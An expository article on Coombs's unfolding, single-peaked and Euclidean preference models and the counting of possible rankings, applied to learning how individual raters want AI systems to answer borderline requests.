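# Locating a Rater's Ideal Point with Unfolding Models and Paired Comparisons

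## What a choice between two options can reveal

An ideal-point model places people and the options they choose among in a single space, and predicts that each person will prefer whichever option is closer to their own point. The American psychologist Clyde Coombs built a measurement method on this idea in the mid-twentieth century and called it unfolding. Psychologists and political scientists have used such models ever since, and some machine-learning researchers now use them to find out how people want AI systems to behave.

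Suppose someone asks an AI system which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, and a few may want to cause one. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) sorted the possible answers to borderline requests into five types. The system can (A) refuse flatly, (B) refuse and give a reason, (C) decline but offer something on a safer related topic, (D) answer in general terms without details a reader could act on, or (E) answer in full.

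One person now sees these answers two at a time and says which of each pair she prefers. She finds A useless and E reckless, and she likes C best. She is a *rater*, someone whose preferences we want to learn from her choices. Each of the five answers is an *option*, and each question that shows her two of them is a *paired comparison*. If her choices are consistent with one another, they give a *ranking*, an order of all the options from best to worst. In this example, her ranking is C, D, B, E, A.

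We can explain this ranking by placing the five answers on a line according to how much they give away, with A at 1, B at 2 and so on up to E at 5, and placing the rater at 3.3. She is 0.3 away from C, 0.7 from D, 1.3 from B, 1.7 from E and 2.3 from A, which is the order in which she ranks them. An *embedding* assigns coordinates to options so that the distances between them mean something. The rater's position, 3.3, is her *ideal point*. The even spacing is only for convenience, and an embedding can have more than one dimension. A second coordinate might stand for how warm or how long an answer is. Economists would describe the same rater by her *utility*, a number for each option that is higher the more she likes it. In an ideal-point model, utility falls as distance from the ideal point grows.

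This rater is invented. On average, the 480 participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues reacted best to full answers, and among the four kinds of refusal they liked D best and the flat refusal least. These averages don't show how many people prefer something in the middle, so they neither support nor rule out the picture.

### Why ask for comparisons

Asking a rater which of two options is better avoids a calibration problem that comes with asking for scores out of ten. One rater's seven is another's five, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Scores do provide more information, since scoring five options settles all the comparisons among them and also shows how far apart they are.

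People also seem to be better at comparing. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants were randomly assigned either to type a number for each item or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. When people judged distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers, and the median participant finished in 84 seconds instead of 305. Apparently people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting.

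However, most of these tasks had a right answer, and judgements about AI behaviour often don't. The task closest to a matter of taste was about advertising taglines, and the gap there was small (29% against 31%). "Error" in that task meant that participants disagreed with one another, which isn't a mistake if their tastes differ. So the experiments are good evidence that comparisons are quicker, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate for values.

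AI developers have a further reason to use comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training AI systems on human judgements, and developers who use it commonly train on relative judgements. Even when an interface lets people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, developers have often reduced the mark to a win or loss before training.

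That reduction loses the strength of each preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method which uses only comparisons can always find the model its developer would like best. A record of wins and losses does not show, for example, that correcting one piece of dangerous medical advice matters more than polishing the style of two other answers. The paper's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The payments were hypothetical and there were only five labellers, but the proof does not depend on their data. The loss is harmless when recovering one rater's ranking, since a ranking contains no amounts, but it would matter to anyone who had to weigh one rater's wishes against another's.

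Comparisons cost less to collect than essays. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for each human preference label, based on the crowdworker costs of an earlier project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a labelling effort with fewer than 20 trained annotators, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, and the team labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week.

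An AI judge's label costs one or two cents. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, models trained on AI labels gave answers at least as helpful as those from models trained on human labels at every matched budget, as judged by another AI. This is a strong argument for using AI labels to build a generally useful assistant, but a much weaker one for using them to learn what a particular rater wants, since that requires asking the rater.

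### Pairs, rankings and bits

Asking about every pair of *n* options takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions. The number of possible rankings is far larger. Any of the *n* options can come first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 second, and so on, which gives *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 rankings. The five answers about household cleaners form 10 pairs and can be ranked in 120 ways. Ten options form 45 pairs and can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

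A yes-or-no answer carries at most one *bit* of information, which is enough to decide between two equally likely halves of the remaining possibilities. (An answer that already follows from earlier ones adds no information.) So *k* answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> rankings. Since *n* options have *n*! possible rankings, the questioner needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) answers to be sure of identifying the right one. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and log<sub>2</sub>(10!) is about 21.8. Twenty-one answers are therefore too few, because they distinguish at most 2,097,152 rankings, but twenty-two are enough, because they can distinguish 4,194,304.

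Ordinary sorting comes close to this limit. One method keeps a ranked list and compares each new option first with the option in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half remains, until only one place is left. For ten options, this takes at most 25 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. It takes fewer because a consistent rater who prefers C to D and D to B must also prefer C to B, so she doesn't need to compare those two.

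Jamieson and Nowak (2011) state in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that a ranking without further structure takes on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. The usual rule of thumb is *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. It is somewhat too high for short lists, giving 33 for ten options, but becomes proportionally more accurate as the list grows. For 100 options, the rule gives 664, the theoretical minimum is 525, and the sorting method above needs at most 573. At $1.30 and one minute per comparison, ranking 100 options would cost about $700 for a single rater and take more than a full workday. Comparing all 4,950 pairs would cost over $6,400.

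### One score for everybody

So far we have assumed that the rater is consistent, but real people are not. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that the same person gives different answers when shown the same pair on different occasions. He used the frequency of each choice to measure how far apart the two options are on a scale. For example, if a judge picks one specimen of handwriting over another 55 times in 100, the two must seem close in quality; if 99 times, they must seem far apart.

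The version of this idea that now dominates AI training is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option *i* a single score *r<sub>i</sub>*, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability of choosing one option over the other is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can never determine the scores themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey that shares its title with the textbook).

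In AI training, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a request and an answer and outputs one number. Developers adjust the network until it tends to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred, then train the AI system to produce answers that the network scores highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most preference training of language models uses Bradley–Terry models of this kind.

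The formula has a term for the option but none for the rater. Liu and colleagues note that this implies everyone who supplies labels shares one underlying set of preferences. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), which proposes ideal points as an alternative for AI training, describes the standard approach as one universal model that treats disagreement between people as noise. Some refinements multiply the difference in scores by a reliability number for each rater. A positive number determines how consistently a rater follows the common order, but it cannot give her a different order.

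When raters disagree, there may be no set of scores that fits their pooled comparisons, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose half the raters rank the five answers C, D, B, E, A, like the rater above, while the other half want the system to be as forthcoming as possible and rank them E, D, C, B, A. In the pooled comparisons, B and C each beat E half the time, so all three need equal scores. But every rater prefers C to B, so C also needs a higher score than B.

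Thurstone was aware of this danger, and thought his method could extend from one judge to a group so long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. Such splits seem common when people judge AI answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting ties and slight preferences, they found disagreement over 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they read by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements had to do with matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and far fewer came from simple mistakes. Some disagreements were about whether the system should refuse, or which of two refusals was better.

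Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these data nevertheless favoured one answer on the contested pairs about as decisively as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every individual label rather than just the majority's choice. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but it is not yet evidence for ideal points, since people can differ systematically without having a favourite point in any space.

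The usual measure for comparing methods of learning a ranking is *Kendall tau distance*, the share of all pairs of options that a guessed ranking puts in the wrong order. It is 0 for a perfect guess, 1 for a complete reversal, and 0.5 on average for a random guess. (Some authors use the number of misordered pairs instead of the share.) The two rankings in the divided population above disagree about C and D, and about E against each of B, C and D, which is four pairs out of ten, or a distance of 0.4. A system that used the second group's ranking to predict the first rater's choices would therefore be wrong on four of the ten pairs. The measure weights all pairs equally, so misordering the two best options counts as much as misordering the two worst.

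Sorting needs so many questions because it doesn't use any information about what the options are like. If the five answers lie on a line in order from A to E, and the rater has an ideal point on that line, then her favourite determines much of her ranking. If her favourite is C, she must prefer B to A and D to E. Jamieson and Nowak showed that, under these assumptions, the average number of well-chosen comparisons needed to find the full ranking can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of options. The assumptions may not hold for the judgements people actually make about AI.

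## Unfolding on a single line

In the household-cleaner example, we knew the order of the five answers before the rater chose anything. Coombs wanted to discover such an order from people's rankings alone. He began work on the problem during a year at Harvard in 1948–49 and published his method in 1950, in *Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement*.

The title refers to a difficulty in measuring preferences. We can measure a table by laying copies of a unit end to end and counting them, but we can't do this with preferences. Thurstone, for whom Coombs had worked as a research assistant, derived distances by assuming that people's choices vary at random in a particular way. In the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, his former student Tversky (1992) writes that Coombs thought such assumptions were strong and mostly impossible to check. Coombs preferred to start from order alone, meaning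 which of two options a rater prefers.

### Folding the line

Coombs placed options and raters on the same line, which he called the *J scale* (J for joint). He called one rater's ranking of the options an *I scale* (I for individual). Folding the J scale at a rater's ideal point, like a strip of paper, produces that rater's I scale. The options then lie in order of their distance from the ideal point, which is the order in which the rater ranks them. The method is called *unfolding* because the researcher starts with only the I scales, each folded at a different and unknown point, and has to work out the J scale from them.

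This model can fit the divided population that no single set of scores could. If the five answers are placed at 1 to 5 on the line, the first group of raters can have ideal points at 3.3 and the second group anywhere above 4.5.

For example, four options, A, B, C and D, might lie at positions 0, 2, 3 and 7. A rater at 4 is 1 away from C, 2 from B, 3 from D and 4 from A, so her ranking is CBDA. Whether she prefers B or D depends only on which side of their midpoint, 4.5, she is on. The four options form six pairs, whose midpoints cut the line into seven intervals. Everyone within an interval has the same ranking.

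| Ideal point | Ranking | Next midpoint to the right |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | ABCD | AB, at 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | BACD | AC, at 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | BCAD | BC, at 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | CBAD | AD, at 3.5 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | CBDA | BD, at 4.5 |
| 4.5 to 5 | CDBA | CD, at 5 |
| above 5 | DCBA | none |

Crossing a midpoint swaps two neighbours in the ranking and leaves everything else alone. Crossing 2.5, for example, turns BCAD into CBAD.

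### Unfolding it again

Suppose a researcher has these seven rankings in a shuffled pile and knows nothing about the positions. Only an option at one end of the line can be anyone's least favourite, because a rater always has an end option farther away than any option in between. In the pile, only A and D ever come last, so they must be the ends. Two of the rankings, ABCD and DCBA, are exact reverses of each other. They come from raters at opposite ends of the line, so the options must lie in the order A, B, C, D. (They could equally run from right to left, since rankings can't tell us which way round the line goes.)

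The researcher can then sort the other rankings by how many pairs they order differently from ABCD. BACD differs on one pair, BCAD on two, and so on up to DCBA, which differs on all six. Each ranking reverses one more pair than the one before it, in the order AB, AC, BC, AD, BD and CD, which is also the order of the midpoints from left to right.

Most of that order follows from the order of the options. The AB midpoint must come before the AC midpoint, for instance, because B is to the left of C. Only BC and AD could have come either way round, and this is where information about distance enters. A rater who answers CBAD prefers C to B, so her ideal point is to the right of the BC midpoint. She also prefers A to D, so it is to the left of the AD midpoint. Therefore the BC midpoint comes first. Writing each letter for the position of its option, we have

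$$\frac{B+C}{2} < \frac{A+D}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad B-A < D-C.$$

So the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. If it had been larger, the AD midpoint would have come before the BC midpoint, and the pile would have contained BCDA instead of CBAD. Once we know the order of the options, a single rater who answers CBAD is enough to show which gap is larger, even though she has given us no numbers.

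With four options, this is all we can learn about distance. Positions 0, 2, 6 and 9 produce the same seven rankings as 0, 2, 3 and 7, although B and C are the neighbours farthest apart on the first line and closest together on the second. Coombs called the result an *ordered metric* scale, which gives the order of the options and a partial order of the distances between them. As Tversky explains, it lies between an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the options, and an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, we can say that one difference is twice another.

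Ranking more options gives more information about distance. A textbook chapter called *A Theory of Data*, after a later book by Coombs, uses the example of how many children people want, from none to five. The interviewer asks for a first choice, then asks whether the person would rather have one more or one fewer if that number were impossible, and so on. Someone who ranks the numbers 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 0 prefers five children to none but two to three, so the distance from none to two must be greater than that from three to five. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 has a stronger implication, that the single step from none to one is longer than the whole distance from two to five. The chapter presents shrinking steps like these as a hypothesis about family size.

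These interview questions can measure distances along the line, but they can't test whether a person's preferences fit it. The interviewer offers only the next number up or down, so someone who wants either no children or three, but not one or two, can't express that preference.

### Other kinds of data

Coombs's *A Theory of Data* (1964) placed unfolding within a general classification of psychological data. In Tversky's account, the classification rests on two distinctions. The first is whether an observation relates two things ("this light is brighter than that one") or compares two pairs ("these two colours are more alike than those two"). The second is whether the things come from one set, such as colours, or from two, such as people and options.

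In the unfolding model, a preference compares the rater's distance from one option with her distance from another, so it involves two pairs, each made up of a person and an option. An answer on a mathematics test involves only one pair, a person and a question, because it depends on whether the person's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Under this scheme, preferences have the same form as judgements of similarity, except that we have no direct comparisons between two options or between two raters. This let researchers analyse preferences with methods for similarity judgements, including in spaces of more than one dimension.

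Carroll and Arabie (1980) presented their survey of scaling methods as an attempt to update and generalise the classification. In *Multidimensional Unfolding*, de Leeuw (2005) called unfolding perhaps the dominant model for measuring both preferences and attitudes.

### Single peaks without distances

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published a related idea that needs no distances in 1948, two years before Coombs. He was interested in votes on quantities such as tax rates. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate was 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be put in one order, shared by everybody, so that each person likes the options less and less on either side of their favourite.

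Black used this property to avoid a paradox of majority voting. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A, so every option loses to another. This cannot happen with single-peaked preferences. If an odd number of voters are lined up in the order of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone on her right prefer it, and any option to its right, because she and everyone on her left prefer it. If the middle voter's favourite is chosen, no one can gain by misreporting their own. Exaggerating in the direction a voter already leans changes nothing, and pretending to lean the other way can only move the result farther from what that voter wants.

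For the order A, B, C, D, eight of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked. Last place must go to A or D, and third place and then second place must each go to one end of what remains. Each of these three choices has two options, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rankings. These are the seven rankings in the table above, plus BCDA.

Preferences are *Euclidean* in one dimension if the options and raters can be placed on a line so that every rater ranks the options from nearest to farthest. This is a stronger condition. CBAD requires the gap between A and B to be smaller than the gap between C and D, and BCDA requires it to be larger, so no J scale with the options in this order can produce both rankings. At most seven of the eight rankings can occur together.

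*Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1993) gives the general formulas. For *n* options in a known order, 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> rankings are single-peaked, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1 of these remain if the order of the midpoints is also fixed. The difference grows quickly with *n*, and for ten options the counts are 512 and 46. The minimum number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a ranking of ten options therefore falls from 22 to 9 if preferences are single-peaked, and to 6 if we also know the order of the midpoints, which gives some information about the distances between options.

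The two conditions are easy to confuse. Tversky describes the rankings that fit the one-dimensional model as those with a single peak, which is correct for any one ranking but not for a group of them. Elkind and colleagues give an example of three voters who rank the options ABCD, BCDA and CBAD. All three rankings are single-peaked on the order A, B, C, D, but they aren't Euclidean on that order or any other. A and D must be at the ends because each is ranked last by some voter, and the ranking ABCD then requires B to be next to A, so the only possible orders are A, B, C, D and its reverse.

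The majority ranking in this example is BCAD, which none of the three voters holds. When preferences are Euclidean on a line and the number of voters is odd, however, the majority ranking is always that of the voter in the middle of the J scale. van Blokland-Vogelesang credits Coombs and the statistician Leo Goodman with proving this in 1954. It holds because each midpoint between two options divides the voters into two sides, and the side with the middle voter has the majority. Single-peakedness alone implies only that the middle voter's favourite wins.

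Late in his career, Coombs worked with George Avrunin to explain why preferences would be single-peaked, using two principles that Tversky quotes: "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". When an AI system gives details about a dangerous subject, for example, each extra detail adds less usefulness and more danger than the one before. The rater's overall satisfaction therefore rises at first and later falls, with a single peak in between. (A concave benefit minus a convex cost is concave.) This is a good argument for single peaks wherever the two principles hold, but it does not support the Euclidean model specifically, because it does not imply that satisfaction falls at the same rate on both sides of the peak or that raters agree about how large each step is.

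### Testing for each property

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, wrote out Coombs's condition formally. We need a function *f* that gives every rater and every option a number, such that rater *a* likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* exactly when

$$|f(a)-f(x)| \le |f(a)-f(y)|.$$

They knew of no simple way to characterise the sets of rankings for which such a function exists, but they thought a researcher could usually tell by inspection when there were few options.

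Fast tests now exist for both properties. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that recognises single-peaked rankings in linear time, so doubling the data roughly doubles the work. Such algorithms build the line from the outside in. If three different options each come last in some ranking, the rankings cannot be single-peaked. Otherwise, the algorithm puts the options that come last at the ends of the line, removes them from the rankings and checks which options now come last.

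To test for Euclidean preferences, we also have to find positions. If we already know the order of the options, we can do this efficiently by solving linear inequalities, because a rater at *p* prefers the left-hand option of a pair exactly when 2*p* is less than the sum of the two options' positions. But the same rankings may be single-peaked on several orders, some of which may have no solution. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1994 how to handle this in polynomial time, which means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data.

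### When the rankings do not all fit

A single careless rater can make a large set of rankings fail either test, so in practice researchers look for the J scale that fits best and report how well it fits.

A ranking usually fits many J scales. BCAD, for example, is possible whether the gap between A and B is smaller or larger than the gap between C and D. Hettmansperger and Thomas (1973), in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, called this a major problem and proposed a way to estimate a probability for each possible J scale from all the raters' rankings together.

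There are also many candidates. Nine options have 181,440 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. For each of these orders, van Blokland-Vogelesang puts the number of possible midpoint orders at 4,451,496,278, compared with twelve for five options and two for four.

van Blokland-Vogelesang's own method chooses among them by counting *inversions*, the misordered pairs that Kendall tau distance is based on. For each candidate J scale, it counts the inversions between each rater's ranking and the closest ranking that the J scale allows. If the options are at 0, 2, 3 and 7, a rater who answers BCDA adds one inversion, because swapping A and D gives BCAD. The best J scale has the lowest total over all raters. A computer program for this method, UNFOLD, searches in a way that guarantees the lowest total, but it can handle only nine options at a time.

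Another approach is to choose the J scale that fits the largest number of raters perfectly. This ignores the difference between a near miss and a ranking that is nowhere close. van Blokland-Vogelesang proves that the two approaches choose the same J scale if the group has one most common ranking and other rankings become rarer with each additional inversion. A standard model with this property is

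$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto e^{-\theta d},$$

where *d* is the number of inversions between a ranking and the group's central ranking, and *θ* is a positive number that is larger when the group is more united. This seems reasonable for a group with one prevailing opinion and some variation around it. A group split into two camps has no single centre, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Other researchers model each choice separately and assume that a rater usually, but not always, chooses the closer option. Coombs ran an experiment in Amsterdam in 1955–56 in which people chose between shades of grey. Tversky credits it with revealing some of the random features of choice and showing that even judgements of a simple sensation could require an ideal point, in this case each person's idea of a perfect grey. Methods that estimate numerical positions can produce degenerate solutions, which fit the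 data well but are uninformative.

van Blokland-Vogelesang tested the inversion method on the answers of 600 people who had said yes or no to five statements about nuclear power. The best J scale ran from acceptance to opposition:

- (A) other energy sources cannot replace nuclear power in the near future
- (B) it is difficult to decide between types of power station
- (C) no nuclear station should operate until the waste problem is solved
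- (D) none should operate until its radiation is proven harmless
- (E) the foreign stations now running should close

The answers of 486 people (81%) fitted this scale perfectly, and the average person's answers contained 0.22 inversions.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants did not rank the statements. The method treats the statements a person accepted as tied above the ones that person rejected, and it breaks the ties in whatever way fits best. A person's answers therefore fit perfectly whenever the accepted statements are next to one another on the line. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns. For any order of the statements, 16 of these patterns meet this condition, so people who answered by tossing a coin would fit perfectly half the time.

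The same article analyses ten statements about car use and the environment, answered by 300 people before an information campaign and another 300 after it. UNFOLD selected nine of the statements. On the J scales that fitted the most people, 49% of the first group and 55% of the second fitted perfectly. Van Blokland-Vogelesang found these results less convincing than those for nuclear power. But only 46 of the 512 possible patterns of nine answers fit any given order, so people answering at random would fit about 9% of the time. Compared with chance, the car-use results are the more impressive. Both sets of figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the method chose the order of the statements, and for car use the statements themselves, to suit the same answers it then scored. Full rankings would have been a harder test, because any one J scale allows at most 11 of the 120 rankings of five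 options.

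## Ideal points in several dimensions

Some groups of raters fit no J scale, because people care about more than one quality of an answer. Two people may want the same amount of detail about household cleaners while one likes a warm tone and the other a brisk one. To represent both, we can give every answer two coordinates, one for detail and one for warmth, and give every rater an ideal point with the same two coordinates. With *d* qualities, options and raters become points in a *d*-dimensional space. Joseph Bennett and William Hays extended Coombs's method in this way in 1960. The rule of choice is unchanged. A rater with ideal point *x* prefers option *a* to option *b* exactly when

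$$\|x-a\| < \|x-b\|,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.

### Hyperplanes and cells

On the J scale, the midpoint between two options separates the ideal points closer to one from those closer to the other. In a plane, the boundary is a straight line that crosses the segment between the options at its midpoint and at a right angle.

Suppose answer B has detail 2 and warmth 1, and answer D has detail 4 and warmth 3. The boundary between them consists of all points whose coordinates add to 5. A rater at (3.3, 1) has a total of 4.3 and prefers B. A rater at (3.3, 2.5) has a total of 5.8 and prefers D, although both want the same amount of detail.

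To see why the boundary is always straight, square both distances. The term ‖*x*‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$2x\cdot(b-a) < \|b\|^2-\|a\|^2.$$

The ideal point now appears only in a weighted sum of its coordinates, so the boundary is flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a *hyperplane* in general. This boundary is called the *bisecting hyperplane* of the two options, and the rater's answer to a paired comparison shows which side of it her ideal point is on.

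Together, the hyperplanes for all pairs cut the space into *cells*. Everyone inside a cell gives the same answer to every question, so each cell corresponds to one ranking. Crossing a hyperplane swaps two neighbours in the ranking, just as crossing a midpoint did on the line.

With three options at the corners of a triangle, the three bisecting lines meet at the point equally far from all three corners. They make six cells, one for each possible ranking. If the options were on a line, only four of the six rankings could occur. The bisecting lines can't enclose a seventh region, as three arbitrary lines usually would, because a rater there would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if she chooses by distance.

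Black found that placing ideal points on a line prevents majority cycles, but in two dimensions they can occur. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB all have cells in the plane, and Elkind and colleagues draw a placement that produces exactly these three. With one rater for each ranking, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Counting the possible rankings

Let *Q*(*n*, *d*) be the largest number of rankings that *n* options in fixed positions allow in *d* dimensions. Jamieson and Nowak use the rule

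$$Q(n,d) = Q(n-1,d) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1),$$

with *Q*(1, *d*) = *Q*(*n*, 0) = 1. The starting values are simple. A single option has only one ranking, and in zero dimensions the rater has only one place to be.

For the main step, suppose that the hyperplanes between *n* − 1 options cut the space into *Q*(*n* − 1, *d*) cells. A new option adds *n* − 1 hyperplanes, one between it and each older option. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into pieces, and each piece splits an old cell in two, so a new hyperplane adds as many cells as it has pieces.

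Each new hyperplane has *d* − 1 dimensions. The older hyperplanes cut it into as many pieces as *n* − 1 options would cut a whole space of *d* − 1 dimensions. Zaslavsky (2010), in *Perpendicular dissections of space*, traces this fact to a 1977 article by Good and Tideman. So each new hyperplane adds *Q*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1) cells. The new hyperplanes do not cut one another any further, because a point where two of them meet is equally far from the new option and two older options, A and B, and so already lies on the old AB hyperplane.

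In one dimension, each new midpoint is a single piece and adds one interval, which gives the earlier formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1. In the plane, three options allow 6 rankings. A fourth option adds three lines, each divided into *Q*(3, 1) = 4 pieces, which brings the total to 6 + 12 = 18 of the 24 possible rankings. The totals for five to nine options are 46, 101, 197, 351 and 583. The tenth option adds nine lines of 37 pieces each, which brings the total to 583 + 333 = 916.

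Ten options in a plane allow at most 916 of the 3,628,800 rankings, or about one in 4,000. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the minimum number of answers needed to identify a ranking falls from 22 to 10. Reaching that minimum would require questions that each split the remaining rankings almost in half, and an algorithm may not be able to find them.

Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝ^d*, give a direct formula for the plane:

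$$Q(n,2) = \frac{3n^4-10n^3+21n^2-14n+24}{24}.$$

For 100 options, this is 12,092,026. The minimum is then 24 answers, against 525 when any ranking is possible.

For large *n*, the count in *d* dimensions grows like

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\,d!}.$$

The reason is that *n* options form about *n*²/2 pairs, and *N* hyperplanes in general position cut a space into roughly *N<sup>d</sup>*/*d*! regions. Bisecting hyperplanes make slightly fewer. In the plane, 45 lines in general position make 1,036 regions, but the 45 bisecting lines of ten options make only 916. For each of the 120 groups of three options, the three bisecting lines meet at a point, which removes the small triangle that would have held circular preferences.

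The minimum number of answers is the logarithm of this count, so it grows like 2*d* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Going from 100 options to 200 adds four answers in the plane, compared with about 720 without the geometric assumption.

All these figures are maxima, and some arrangements of the options allow fewer rankings. Carbonero and colleagues prove that the minimum is 2*n* − 2, which occurs when the options are evenly spaced on a line, because many of their midpoints coincide. The five evenly spaced answers about household cleaners allow only 8 rankings, while uneven spacing would allow up to 11.

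### How many dimensions are enough

The savings depend on having many more options than dimensions. If *n* is at most *d* + 1, then *Q*(*n*, *d*) = *n*! and the model allows every ranking. For example, suppose four options are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A rater at the centre is equally far from all four, so a slight move in the right direction can give her any of the 24 rankings.

This matters for AI systems, which often represent text by long lists of coordinates. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) gives the usual length as about a thousand. Unless fifty answers in such a space lay close to a much smaller subspace, an ideal point could produce any ranking of them, so assuming that raters have ideal points would predict nothing about their rankings.

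A small number of raters causes the same problem. Any *m* raters fit in *m* dimensions, no matter how many options they rank or in what order. Elkind and colleagues construct such a fit by reserving one axis for each rater. On rater *i*'s axis, her favourite option has coordinate −1, her second choice −2, and so on. Her own point is far out on the positive side of that axis and at zero on all the others. At that distance, differences along her own axis outweigh differences along the others, so the options' distances from her point follow her ranking. A perfect fit for three raters in three dimensions is therefore no evidence that they have ideal points.

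The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier combined these two limits in 2007. The smallest number of dimensions that suffices for every possible set of rankings by *m* raters of *n* options lies between min(*m* − 1, *n* − 1) and min(*m*, *n* − 1). Elkind and colleagues describe finding the exact value as an open problem. For 500 raters and ten options, both limits are nine, so nine is the exact value.

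The lower limit comes from a longer version of the majority cycle. Four raters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC cannot all fit in a plane. If the options are the corners of a rectangle, in the order ABCD, the squared distances from any point in the plane to A and C add up to the same total as those to B and D. But a rater who answers ABCD is closer to A than to B and closer to C than to D, so her total for A and C would have to be smaller. For any other four points in the plane, a similar equation holds with different weights, and at least one of the four raters violates it. In general, a cycle of *k* raters and *k* options does not fit in *k* − 2 dimensions.

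### Recognising Euclidean preferences

A set of rankings is *d*-Euclidean if the raters and options can be placed in *d* dimensions so that every rater ranks nearer options higher. A computer can test this quickly in one dimension. Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, proved that the test is NP-hard for every fixed *d* of 2 or more, which means that a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve many other problems quickly that computer scientists believe are hard.

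The difficulty arises because the coordinates of raters and options are both unknown, and the inequality for each comparison multiplies them together. Peters shows that the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Even writing down a solution can be impractical, since some sets of rankings fit in the plane only if the coordinates have exponentially many digits. A researcher also cannot check the data against a finite list of forbidden patterns, because no finite list is complete.

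These results concern the worst case, and real data might be easier. Peters ran a leading solver on real rankings from a public collection, allowing an hour for each set. Except for trivial sets with three options, the solver could not determine whether any set he tried fit in two or three dimensions. In practice, researchers look for an approximate placement and improve it step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

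If ties count as agreement, placing all the raters at the centre of a circle in the plane and all the options on its edge fits every set of rankings, because every rater is equally far from every option. The definition used here excludes this trivial solution by requiring each rater to be strictly closer to the option she prefers.

Questioning a rater is still not hard when the positions of the options are already known. Each of her answers gives a linear inequality in the coordinates of her ideal point, and a computer can quickly check whether any point satisfies all of them.

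### The error when preferences are arbitrary

If a rater's true ranking has no cell, a model can at best fit a nearby ranking that has one. Thorburn and colleagues studied how often this happens and how large the error is. They assumed that every strict ranking is equally likely to be the rater's true preference.

They first asked what share of all possible sets of rankings are not *d*-Euclidean. The exact share seems too hard to calculate, so they derived a minimum from the cycles described above. They divided the options into separate groups of *d* + 2, chose one cycle for each group, and calculated the probability that random raters would complete at least one of them. For 100 raters and ten options in the plane, their formula gives a minimum above 99%. The true share is higher because the calculation ignores all other cycles and other ways of failing to fit.

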